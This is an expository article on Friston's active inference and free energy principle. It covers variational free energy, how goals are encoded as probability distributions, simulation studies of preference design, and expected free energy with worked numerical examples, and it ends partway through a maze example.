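# Free energy and active inference as an account of goal-directed behaviour

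## What does it mean to act by minimising free energy?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues have developed since the 2000s. It treats working out what is going on and deciding what to do as one kind of task, which is to reduce a statistical quantity called free energy. Researchers have used the theory to simulate eye movements, reading, navigation and addiction, and some now use it to build artificial agents.

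A human body has to keep its core temperature near 37°C. The brain can't measure that temperature directly. It relies on noisy signals from nerve endings, so a hot signal may come from an overheating body or from a healthy one standing beside a stove. When a hot signal arrives unexpectedly, the brain can revise its estimate of the body's temperature until the signal is less surprising, or the body can sweat and move into the shade until the signal stops. In *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024) describe perception as changing one's beliefs to fit the data, and action as changing the data to fit one's beliefs. The theory needs probability theory to measure the mismatch between beliefs and data, and to determine when a belief has changed enough.

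### The terms

A probability model assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Suppose the model gives probability 0.8 to a body near 37°C and 0.2 to a body that is too hot. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.22 for "near 37°C" and 1.61 for "too hot". A certain outcome has surprisal zero. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that surprisal doesn't require anyone to feel surprised. It does depend on whose model is used. Friston (2010) gives the example of being out of water, which is surprising for a fish but ordinary for many other animals.

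Entropy is the average surprisal expected under a model. For the 0.8/0.2 model it is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50. A 50–50 model has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution q is from another, p:

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

With q at 50–50 and p at 0.8/0.2, the KL divergence is 0.22. Swapping the two gives 0.19, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. The theory relies on the fact that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) sets out this property along with the definitions.

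The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.27. Higher scores get higher probabilities, but no probability is exactly zero.

The body's real temperature is a hidden state, which the brain has to infer from an observation, the signal from the nerves. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations. It usually consists of a prior, the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood, the probability of each observation given each hidden state. Suppose the prior is the 0.8/0.2 model above, and a hot signal occurs with probability 0.1 when the body is near 37°C and 0.6 when it is too hot. The joint probability of a temperature near 37°C and a hot signal is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

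A generative model belongs to the agent and may be wrong about the world. It also normally has far fewer states than the world does. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes this model from the generative process, which is the real causes that produce the signals.

### Free energy as a bound on surprisal

Once a hot signal o has arrived, the agent needs a new belief about the hidden state s. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, the posterior p(s | o), which is the joint probability p(o, s) divided by p(o), the overall probability of the signal. But p(o) can be hard to compute because it requires summing p(o, s) over every possible hidden state. This is easy with two states, but thirty yes-or-no features of the world have more than a billion combinations.

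Variational inference, a standard method in statistics and machine learning, gets round the sum. The agent picks a trial belief q(s) and scores it with the variational free energy:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Everything in this expression is available to the agent, since q is its own belief and p(o, s) is its own model. Now write the joint probability as p(s | o) × p(o). The expression becomes

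F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The last term is the surprisal of the signal. The divergence before it cannot be negative, so the free energy F is an upper bound on the surprisal, and equals it only when q is the exact posterior. Lowering F by adjusting q brings the belief closer to the posterior, even though the agent never computes the posterior.

Writing the joint probability the other way round, as p(o | s) × p(s), gives a more intuitive reading:

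F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

The divergence is now from the prior and is called complexity. It measures how far the agent has moved from what it believed before. The sum is called accuracy, and is the average log-probability that the belief gives to the signal. A good belief explains the signal without moving further from the prior than it has to. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) also expresses free energy as an average energy minus an entropy, which is where the name comes from. In this form, −ln p(o, s) plays the role that energy has in physics.

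The joint probability of the hot signal is 0.08 with a normal temperature and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 with overheating. These add up to 0.20, so the surprisal of the signal is 1.61, and the exact posterior is 0.4 for a normal temperature and 0.6 for overheating. Four trial beliefs score as follows.

| Belief that the body is too hot | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the prior, unrevised) | 0 | −1.94 | 1.94 |
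| 0.5 | 0.22 | −1.41 | 1.63 |
| 0.6 (the exact posterior) | 0.38 | −1.23 | 1.61 |
| 1.0 (certainty) | 1.61 | −0.51 | 2.12 |

Free energy is lowest at a belief of 0.6, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives, and there it equals the surprisal of 1.61. Keeping the old belief gives a higher free energy because, although its complexity is zero, it explains the signal badly. Jumping to certainty explains the signal best, but free energy is again higher because this is much too large a change from the old belief.

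After that, changing beliefs cannot reduce free energy any further, because perception has already closed the gap between free energy and surprisal. The remaining 1.61 is the surprisal of the hot signal itself, which only action can reduce, by changing the signal. Under this model, the absence of a hot signal has probability 0.8 and surprisal 0.22, so if sweating and shade stop the hot signal, free energy can fall from 1.61 to 0.22.

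This works as an account of behaviour only because the model gives high probability to the temperatures the body needs. A model that accurately reflected months of fever would make fever unsurprising. Da Costa and colleagues accept that agents may therefore have an optimism bias, meaning that their model gives a higher probability to preferred sensations than a neutral observer would. Most current models put these preferences in a separate component, the goal distribution.

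Newcomers often ask why an agent that avoids surprisal does not shut itself in a dark, quiet room. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, answer that agents do this when they go to bed, but cannot stay there because dehydration and low blood sugar soon produce surprising states. This answer holds for an agent whose model makes thirst improbable. The explanation therefore depends mainly on what the model contains, since an agent with a different model could minimise surprisal by staying in the room.

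Adding any non-negative quantity to surprisal gives an upper bound on it. Free energy is a useful choice because the agent can compute it, and because the gap between it and surprisal measures the error in the agent's belief. In large models, computing it requires a further simplification, usually the mean-field approximation. This treats groups of hidden variables as independent under q, so that thirty yes-or-no features need thirty numbers instead of a billion. Kenny describes the procedure, which updates one group at a time while holding the others fixed. No update increases the divergence, but the process can settle in a local minimum, and if the true posterior contains dependencies that q leaves out, free energy always stays above surprisal.

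### A principle, a theory and many models

The free energy principle and active inference involve different claims, and the evidence bears on them differently, although writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

The free energy principle is a claim about any system that persists. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) introduce it with the question "if things exist, what must they do?" They assume a system that keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, as a living body does, and that has a boundary separating its inside from its outside. This boundary is called a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. Skin is the common example. They derive from these assumptions that the internal states will behave as if they encoded probabilistic beliefs about the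 outside, and that the whole system will behave as if it were minimising surprisal. The derivation assumes nothing about brains, so the principle applies to far more than brains. The same paper calls the principle almost tautological and compares it with the principle of least action in physics, which is not enough by itself to show someone how to throw a ball.

Active inference is a narrower idea, a theory of how agents perceive, plan and act. In this theory, agents do all three by using a generative model and minimising variational free energy over past observations and a related score, expected free energy, over possible plans. Da Costa and colleagues divide active inference into a principle, which follows from assumptions about living systems, and a process theory, which is a hypothesis about the computations neurons carry out.

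One can accept active inference without accepting the free energy principle. Kenny sees no need to appeal to the principle for an agent in a world of discrete states and time steps. In this approach, the agent treats future states and observations as further hidden variables and minimises a single KL divergence over past and future together. This divergence is the variational free energy for perception, and for action it differs from a version of expected free energy by one entropy term. If that is right, doubts about the physics of self-organising systems do not automatically apply to the account of decision-making.

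To test a particular model against data, a researcher chooses the hidden states, observations and preferences for one task and compares the model's output with what people or neurons do. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, a brain-imaging study from 2020, applied an active inference model to human choices alongside models from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise reward. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, from August 2026, simulates neural activity with a generative model that has several levels. If a model fits poorly, that counts against it, but a supporter can write another. A good fit supports the model and perhaps the theory, but has little bearing on the claim about everything that persists.

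### The decision process most models use

Nearly all the models of choice are built on a partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some hidden state, the agent receives an observation that depends on that state, and the agent takes an action that affects the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees observations but never the states themselves. If the observations revealed the state exactly, the model would be the ordinary Markov decision process of reinforcement learning, which *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) treats as a special case.

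The literature labels the parts with letters. A is the table of likelihoods, B holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and D is the prior over the first state. C, in many papers, is the goal distribution. Multiplying D, B and A together along the sequence gives the generative model for a whole episode:

p(observations, states | actions) = p(s₁) × Π p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × Π p(oₜ | sₜ)

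Actions affect observations only by changing the hidden state. Sweating, for example, cools the body, and a cooler body sends fewer hot signals.

van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, show how beliefs move through this structure using nothing beyond Bayes' rule, and treat the variational methods as cheaper approximations to the same calculation. The agent first predicts and then corrects. After the hot signal it believes 0.4 "near 37°C" and 0.6 "too hot". Suppose that moving into the shade cools an overheated body to normal within one step half the time and leaves a normal body as it is. The prediction for the next step is then 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for "near 37°C", and the agent expects no hot signal with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Had the body stayed put with its temperature unchanged, that figure would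 have been 0.60. If the signal does stop, Bayes' rule raises the belief in a normal temperature from 0.7 to 0.84.

The same method handles tasks in which gathering information is useful. In van Oostrum and colleagues' example, a T-shaped maze has a reward in either its left or right arm, and a cue at a fourth location shows which. The four locations and two possible reward positions give eight hidden states. The agent starts out believing that the two reward positions are equally likely. If it visits the cue, it learns for certain where the reward is, but observing the cue from anywhere else gives it no information.

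In active inference, a policy is a sequence of future actions, such as "go to the cue, then go left". In reinforcement learning, it usually means a rule that assigns an action to every state. An active inference agent calculates the expected free energy of each policy and applies a softmax to the negated values, so policies with lower expected free energy get higher probabilities. It draws a policy from these probabilities, carries out the first action, observes the result and repeats the process.

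An agent can learn the entries in the tables from experience, on a slower timescale than it updates its beliefs about the current state. It can also revise which states the model contains, on a still slower timescale. Newer specifications add parts but keep the same basic structure. The model in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), for example, covers several kinds of observation at once, such as what the eye sees and where it points, and its transitions between states depend on "paths", only some of which the agent can control.

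### From the cortex to discrete choices

Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the 1860s that perception is unconscious inference. Machine-learning researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, later noticed that approximate Bayesian inference amounts to minimising a quantity with the same mathematical form as free energy in physics. Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, combined these ideas in an account of the sensory brain. On this account, the cortex is a hierarchy in which higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send back prediction errors, the part of the signal that the predictions missed. Perceiving means adjusting the higher-level estimates until the errors shrink, and learning means adjusting the connections so that errors are smaller on average. The theory offered an explanation for known effects, such as the weaker response of neurons to a repeated stimulus, but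 it did not cover action.

By 2006 Friston was arguing that action, too, minimises free energy. In 2009 he and his colleagues applied the idea to simulated agents. They argued that an agent can lower free energy by changing what it senses as well as what it believes, and set out to show that such an agent needs no separate notion of reward. In one simulation the agent expected to move along a looping, chaotic path known as the Lorenz attractor, although nothing in the environment would produce such a path and anything left alone there drifted to rest. Because the agent held this expectation with great confidence, it removed the prediction error by moving, and so traced the path. In another simulation the agent solved the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back away from its goal to gain momentum. The researchers described the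 agent's goal as a probability distribution over desired states.

These papers are also the source of a lasting confusion between variational and thermodynamic free energy. The 2005 article refers to the brain's free energy "as defined in statistical physics", while the 2009 paper warns against confusing the two. Kenny finds that Friston's early writing often conflates them and considers this unnecessary for understanding active inference. Variational free energy depends on a model, a belief and some data, so one can compute it for a brain, a thermostat or a spreadsheet without measuring physical energy.

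The early models worked in continuous time, which suits reflexes and limb movements better than a choice between two options in a psychology experiment. In 2013 Friston and colleagues moved to discrete steps and Markov decision processes, conceding that this made the models somewhat less biologically realistic. They proposed that agents choose policies under a prior belief that those policies will make the states they can reach resemble the states they want. *Active inference and learning*, from 2016, added learning and an account of habits in which they form as an agent repeats goal-directed behaviour in unchanging circumstances. A 2017 process theory interpreted each step of the calculation as a signal that neurons might compute or exchange. Most of the models that researchers have since compared with human choices descend from this discrete version, in which the modeller has to write down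 what the agent wants as a probability distribution.

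## How is a goal written as an energy function?

People usually describe a goal by saying how good or bad various outcomes are. Modellers turn such a description into a probability distribution with a formula from statistical physics, where a system in warm surroundings is more likely to occupy a state of low energy than a state of high energy. The modeller gives each outcome a score r, positive for a reward and negative for a punishment, and sets the outcome's energy to −r. The goal distribution C then gives outcome o the probability

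C(o) = exp[r(o)/T] / Σ exp[r(o′)/T]

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over every possible outcome. This is the softmax function applied to the scores after dividing them by T. Physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write it with the inverse temperature β = 1/T, and describe β as a measure of how motivated the agent is to occupy the most rewarding states.

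Suppose a bird searches a bush and may find berries, find nothing or get stung. The modeller scores these outcomes +2, 0 and −2. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which add up to 8.52. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the goal distribution. The table also shows the results for a higher and a lower temperature.

| Outcome | Score | Energy | Probability at T = 2 | at T = 1 | at T = 0.5 |
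|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berries | +2 | −2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.018 |
| Sting | −2 | +2 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

The outcomes rank in the same order at every temperature, but a lower temperature puts more probability on the best one. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the outcome with the highest score, or is split equally among the outcomes tied for it. As T grows large, the three probabilities approach one third each, and the bird in effect has no goal.

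The surprisal of an outcome under C is its energy divided by T, plus a constant that is the same for all outcomes. At T = 1 the constant is ln 8.52, or 2.14, so the surprisal is 0.14 for berries, 2.14 for nothing and 4.14 for a sting. An agent that seeks outcomes with low surprisal under its goal distribution therefore also seeks outcomes with low energy.

### What the scores do and do not fix

Dividing the probability of one outcome by that of another removes the total, and leaves

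C(a) / C(b) = exp{[r(a) − r(b)] / T}

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the modeller adds 5 to every score, the bird's outcomes score 7, 5 and 3. Each exponential and their total become e⁵ times larger, so the probabilities stay at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, make the same point about the logarithms of the probabilities, which a modeller can set only up to an additive constant. "Reward" and "punishment" are therefore relative terms here. A bird for which every outcome is painful can have the same goal distribution as one for which every outcome is pleasant.

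The units of the scores don't matter by themselves either, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. Sajid and colleagues give their simulated agent log-preferences of +4 for a rewarding outcome and −4 for an unrewarding one, so the first is e⁸, or about 2,981, times more probable than the second. Berries and a sting have the same probability ratio at T = 0.5. In another simulation, they convert the environment's score of −100 for a bad outcome into a log-preference of −ln 5, which makes that outcome a fifth as probable as a neutral one. This amounts to choosing a temperature of about 62. The environment doesn't determine the temperature, so the modeller has to choose it or fit it to data.

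Adding an outcome lowers the probability of all the others. If the bird may also find seeds, with a score of +1, the total of the exponentials rises from 8.52 to 11.24. Seeds get a probability of 0.242, while the probability of berries falls from 0.867 to 0.657, of nothing from 0.117 to 0.089, and of a sting from 0.016 to 0.012. Finding berries is still 7.4 times as probable as finding nothing, so the lower probability does not mean that the bird cares less about berries relative to the original outcomes.

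Modellers can still change the goal by accident if they don't think about how finely they have divided the outcomes. Suppose a modeller splits "nothing" into "bare bush" and "unripe berries" and scores both at zero. Each gets a probability of 0.105, for a total of 0.210, whereas the single outcome had 0.117. The bird's situation is the same, but the goal distribution now gives almost twice as much probability to going hungry.

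The formula can also be inverted. For any distribution C with no zero probabilities, a modeller can set r = T ln C to recover scores that would produce it. Sajid and colleagues note that one can therefore read a reward function as a log-preference, and vice versa, although they argue that matching a distribution is a different aim from maximising reward. An outcome with zero probability would need infinite energy. Risk here is the KL divergence between a plan's predicted outcomes and the goal distribution, so it would be infinite for any plan with any chance of producing that outcome. A modeller can avoid this by giving the outcome a very small probability instead.

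For a sequence of outcomes, the scores add and the probabilities multiply. Da Costa and colleagues use this to extend the goal distribution from single states to whole paths. Berries followed by a sting score 2 − 2 = 0, and finding nothing twice scores 0 + 0 = 0. Each path has probability 0.014 at T = 1, so the two are equally desirable under this goal. A modeller who thinks a sting after a meal is worse than finding nothing twice has to score the paths directly.

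The literature also uses a second temperature. The one above sets how sharp the goal is, while the second controls how reliably the agent picks the plan with the best score. An agent can therefore have a very sharp goal and still choose between plans almost at random. Da Costa and colleagues use β for the inverse temperature of the goal, but Sajid and colleagues use it for the temperature of the choice between plans.

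### Goals over states and goals over observations

A modeller can attach the scores to hidden states, such as the body's real temperature, or to observations, such as the signal from the nerves. The choice can change what counts as success. If the goal is to have no hot signals, an agent whose model includes both actions could satisfy it equally well by cooling the body or numbing the nerves, whereas only cooling the body would satisfy a goal defined over the body's temperature.

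Goals over observations and goals over states each have practical advantages and drawbacks. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, point out that goals over observations are easy to specify, since a snapshot of the environment in the desired condition is enough. But if the observation is a camera image, few images will match the snapshot closely, and programmers have rarely used such goals for artificial agents. A goal over states avoids the matching problem, but the modeller needs to know what the states are. When a neural network learns its own internal states, they may have no clear meaning, which would leave a person unable to score them. One compromise is to show the network some preferred observations, let it infer the states behind them and use those states as the goal.

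There is also a mathematical difficulty, which Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, set out with a small example. The world has two states and two observations, and the observation matches the state only 60% of the time. The modeller wants the agent to see observation 1 with probability 0.8. Let x be the probability that the matching goal over states gives to state 1. Then

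0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

which gives x = 2 and leaves −1 for state 2. These are not probabilities, so no goal over states corresponds to this goal over observations. The reason is easy to see. Even an agent that was always in state 1 would see observation 1 only 60% of the time, and an agent that was always in state 2 would see it 40% of the time. Every goal over states therefore implies a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for observation 1. In terms of energy at T = 1, the scores of the two observations can differ by at most ln 1.5, or 0.41, which is far less than the difference between berries and a sting.

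The general rule is C_o = A C_s, where C_s is the goal over states, C_o is the goal over observations and A is the table of likelihoods. The goals over observations that are consistent with the model are exactly the weighted averages of the columns of A. Noisier observations make the columns more alike, which leaves fewer consistent goals. In the body-temperature model, even a normal temperature produces a hot signal 10% of the time, so a goal of 5% hot signals would require a normal temperature to have a probability of 1.1, which is impossible. If every state produces its own unmistakable observation, the modeller may choose any goal over observations.

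The restriction arises when a goal over states and a goal over observations have to belong to one joint distribution. The usual proofs relating different formulas for scoring a plan assume that they do, since the proofs move from one kind of goal to the other. Champion and colleagues stress that working programs exist and that a program can use either kind of goal by itself. But one cannot assume that a program with goals over states does the same thing as a program with goals over observations. Where both kinds are needed, Champion and colleagues consider goals over states safer, because a goal over states always implies a valid goal over observations.

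Older papers often write the goal distribution as P(o), which is also the symbol for the probability that the model assigns to an observation. Champion and colleagues keep the two apart, because an agent's preferences need not agree with its predictions. They also show that if the goal distribution and the generative model have the same likelihoods p(o | s) and the same posteriors p(s | o), then the goal and the prior over states must be equal too. By Bayes' rule, each posterior is proportional to the likelihood times a distribution over states, which is the goal in one case and the prior in the other, so the agent would want what it expected. They find this problem in an earlier derivation, but not in more recent presentations of the theory.

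### Sharp or spread out, fixed or changing

After choosing what to score, the modeller must also decide how concentrated the goal distribution should be and whether to use the same one at every time step. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) found in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that the literature had given these decisions hardly any attention, and tested them in a simulation.

Their agents lived in a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right corner, with no obstacles. An agent could always see which tile it was on, but had to learn what its four actions did. It had no record of the actions it had taken, so it had to infer them from where it had been. An episode lasted five steps, which left time for four moves. Only six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves reach the corner, each with two moves down and two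 to the right in some order.

Torresan and colleagues compared four kinds of goal distribution. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spread it over several, with more on tiles fewer moves from the target. Hard and soft goals each had two versions. In one, the target was the final corner at every time step. In the other, which they call goal shaping, the target changed from step to step to mark out a path to that corner. They trained ten agents with each kind of goal for 200 episodes.

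| Goal distribution | Agents that reached the corner |
|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | 100% in every episode from the 8th onwards |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn, and below 100% in several episodes even after the 17th |
| Soft, without goal shaping | At least 60% in most episodes, after a sharp drop near the 50th |
| Hard, without goal shaping | At least 60% in most episodes, after a smaller drop near the 50th |

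Goal shaping made the biggest difference, as expected, since it specifies where the agent should be at every step. Hard goals helped when there was a path to follow. Without one, soft goals did slightly better, with agents on the corner tile 15% of the time, compared with 14.2% for hard goals. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps, in which case the maximum is 20%, because an agent can be on the corner only at the last of the five steps. A gap of 0.8 points between two groups of ten agents is too small to support a general preference for soft goals.

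The agents with goal shaping settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. Those without it made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes and learned more about what each action does. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if a route were blocked, but did not test this.

Soft goals with shaping had a different problem, because no plan can match a soft goal once the agent has learned the grid. The agent can then predict exactly which tile a plan will lead to, so its prediction puts all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spreads it over several. In the simulation, the risk of every plan the researchers plotted settled between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between the plans that reached the corner and those that didn't. A modeller may use a soft goal to mean that one tile is best but nearby ones are acceptable, but the KL divergence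 also penalises a plan for being certain to reach the best tile.

### Why an untried plan can look good

In the agents without goal shaping, some plans that missed the corner scored better than plans that reached it. The agents had rarely tried these better-scoring plans. When an agent does not know where a plan leads, it spreads its prediction over many tiles. A spread-out prediction is closer to a sharp goal than a confident prediction of the wrong tile is.

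Suppose a hard goal puts a probability of 0.92 on the target tile and 0.01 on each of the other eight. If the agent is certain that it will be on the target, the risk for that step is −ln 0.92, or 0.08. If it is certain that it will be on some other tile, the risk is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. If it considers all nine tiles equally likely, the risk is 1.91. The totals over four moves are as follows.

| Plan | Total risk when the corner is the target at every step | Total risk when the target moves along a path |
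|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and reaches the corner | 13.9 | 0.3 (if it follows that path) |
| Familiar, and on a wrong tile at every step | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Completely untried | 7.6 | 7.6 |

With a fixed target, even a successful plan spends three steps on tiles that the agent knows are wrong, and it incurs the full penalty for each. The untried plan incurs a moderate penalty at all four steps, which adds up to less. With a moving target, the successful plan is on the right tile at every step, so its total penalty is much lower than the untried plan's. This agrees with the results of Torresan and colleagues, in which only the agents with hard goals and goal shaping clearly rated a successful plan above all the others.

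Two features of the model kept the other agents from failing more often. The probability of a plan also depends on its variational free energy, which was high for the untried plans and so made them less probable. For each possible action, the agents also added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with it, then took the action with the highest total. The six successful plans all begin with a move down or to the right, so together they could outweigh a misleading plan even when it was the most probable one.

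The attraction of untried plans is partly useful. When an agent tries one, it learns where the plan leads, its prediction becomes sharp, and the plan loses its appeal if it misses the corner. In some agents, the probabilities of these plans began to fall from about the 160th episode. Torresan and colleagues describe this as a hidden drive to explore, which comes from the risk term and adds to the terms that explicitly reward information gain. They also suggest that softer goals limit the problem, but the evidence for this is mainly the small difference in success rates. Changing the goal distribution also changes how much the agent explores.

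### Writing a goal and designing a reward

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying the goal distribution amounts to designing a reward function. A hard goal resembles a sparse reward, which an agent receives only at the target, and a soft goal resembles a dense reward, which increases as the agent gets closer. Goal shaping corresponds to reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. Many programs treat the reward signal from a standard test environment as another observation and make its high values the preferred ones. Mazzaglia and colleagues caution that this works well only where somebody has already engineered the environment carefully.

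Sajid and colleagues put more weight on whether the goal belongs to the environment or the agent. In reinforcement learning the environment usually supplies the reward, while in active inference the preference belongs to the agent, so two agents in the same environment can have different goals. This distinction changes how researchers describe a problem, but it does not determine which numbers they should use to represent the goal.

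A simulation by Sajid and colleagues shows how a plausible choice of preferences can easily go wrong. An agent crosses a frozen lake, three tiles by three, to reach a Frisbee and avoid a hole. It knows which two tiles hold them, but not which is which. Reaching the Frisbee earns 100 points, and an episode ends there, at the hole or after 15 moves. When the researchers made only the Frisbee desirable, the agents scored 99.5 on average and took about three moves. With no preferences at all, they scored 44. When the researchers made only the hole undesirable, the agents scored zero, because they stayed away from both tiles until time ran out. The Frisbee and the plain ice then had the same energy, so the agents had nothing to gain by risking the hole. The reinforcement learning agents in the study did the same, which supports the view that active inference and reinforcement learning share this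 problem.

### Learning the goal

If goals are hard to write by hand, an agent might learn them. In *On efficient computation in active inference*, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) have the designer specify only the final goal state. A procedure inspired by Z-learning, a method from control theory, then works out suitable preferences to guide the agent along the way, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate distribution for each time step. They tested it on grid worlds, where it is clear what the final state should be.

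*Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) learns the goal distribution from expert demonstrations. The paper connects this to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. The goal still comes from outside the agent, but the designer can show what they want instead of specifying it numerically.

An agent can also learn preferences from its own experience. In Sajid and colleagues' method, the agent keeps a count for each outcome, starting at 1, and raises the count whenever that outcome occurs. Dividing each count by the total gives the goal distribution. With three possible outcomes, each starts with a probability of one third. If the agent then falls into the hole five times and no other outcome occurs, the counts become 6, 1 and 1, so the hole has a probability of 0.75 and the other two outcomes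 have 0.125 each. The hole's energy has fallen only because the agent kept falling into it.

On the frozen lake, this produced agents with opposite goals. Some came across the hole first, fell in repeatedly and learned to prefer it, while others kept finding the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. In a further simulation, the agent learned about the lake and its own preferences at the same time. It explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Learned preferences could also vary over time without anyone specifying this. One agent came to favour safe ice for the first three steps and the goal after that. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) extends the approach to Pepper, an agent built from neural networks that receives no reward in training or testing and must balance exploring against satisfying the preferences it has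 formed.

Champion and colleagues leave open whether preferences learned by counting are consistent with the agent's table of likelihoods. A more basic concern is that such preferences may not serve the designer's purpose. Sajid and colleagues count a hole-seeking agent as successful because it has settled into a stable way of behaving, though they accept that this would be undesirable for someone with a particular task in mind. Counting can explain how an agent comes to prefer what is familiar, but a designer who wants the agent to seek the Frisbee still has to build that preference in or demonstrate it.

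## How does a goal distribution lead to a choice?

A goal distribution assigns probabilities to outcomes, but an agent chooses between actions, whose outcomes are usually uncertain. An active inference agent therefore updates its belief about the present state, predicts the observations each policy would bring, and scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, where lower is better. As in the decision process described earlier, a softmax over −G converts these scores into policy probabilities. The agent carries out only the first action of the chosen policy, then repeats the cycle.

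van Oostrum and colleagues set out this cycle in its simplest form. Other versions put two more terms into the softmax. One is a habit term, which favours policies the agent usually follows. The other is the variational free energy of each policy, which measures how badly the policy explains the observations so far. This second term affects the next action only if the agent has to infer its own past actions, and its habits make some future actions more likely after certain past ones. An agent that remembers what it did can leave the term out.

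### Two forms of the same score

Expected free energy has two main forms. The first is

G(π) = −E[KL[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)]] − E[ln C(o)]

Here q(s | π) is the agent's belief about future states if it follows policy π, and q(s | o, π) is the same belief after it has seen observation o. E is an average over the observations the agent expects under the policy. The first average is the information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to change. The second is the expected log-probability of the observations under the goal distribution C. Both have minus signs, so a policy scores well if it is informative and brings wanted outcomes.

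The second form is

G(π) = KL[q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E[H[p(o | s)]]

The divergence is called the risk. H is entropy, and its average is called the ambiguity, which is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the state. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, relate both names to behavioural economics. Economists usually mean the spread of possible payoffs by risk, but in this section it always means the divergence.

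Bayes' rule connects the two forms:

q(s | o, π) / q(s | π) = p(o | s) / q(o | π)

The average logarithm of the left side is the information gain. The average logarithm of the right side is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into the first form gives

G(π) = E[H[p(o | s)]] − H[q(o | π)] − E[ln C(o)]

The last two terms together are the risk, which completes the proof. The proof assumes that the goal is a distribution over observations, that observations depend only on the state, that the agent uses the same table of likelihoods to make predictions and to update its beliefs, and that its updated belief is the exact posterior. If the posterior is approximate, the two forms differ by a further divergence that measures the approximation error.

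### A worked example

Suppose a prize, with a score of +2, is in the left or right arm of a maze with equal probability, and a shock, with a score of −2, is in the other arm. A cue at a third location shows which arm has the prize. Reading it has a score of 0, as does waiting at the start. The agent has two moves, and once it enters an arm it has to stay there. These are the scores of the bird in the berry bush, so at a temperature of 1 the surprisals under the goal distribution are again 0.14 for the prize, 2.14 for a neutral outcome and 4.14 for the shock. (They are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.)

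The table scores the first move in both forms. The last row is for a cue that is right only 80% of the time.

| First move | Information gain | Expected surprisal under the goal | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cue | 0.69 | 2.14 | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Enter an arm | 0.69 | 2.14 | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Wait at the start | 0 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0 | 2.14 |
| Read an unreliable cue | 0.19 | 2.14 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 1.95 |

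The expected surprisal is the same in every row because the prize and the shock average out to the neutral score. Reading the cue and entering an arm also give the same information. The cue shows where the prize is, and so does finding the prize or getting a shock. Both moves remove a fifty-fifty uncertainty, which is worth ln 2, or 0.69. After one step the agent has no reason to prefer either. (Each reading of the cue is a separate observation with the neutral outcome's goal probability of 0.117, so the goal probabilities add up to more than 1. Rescaling them would add the same constant to every step of every policy and leave the choice unchanged.)

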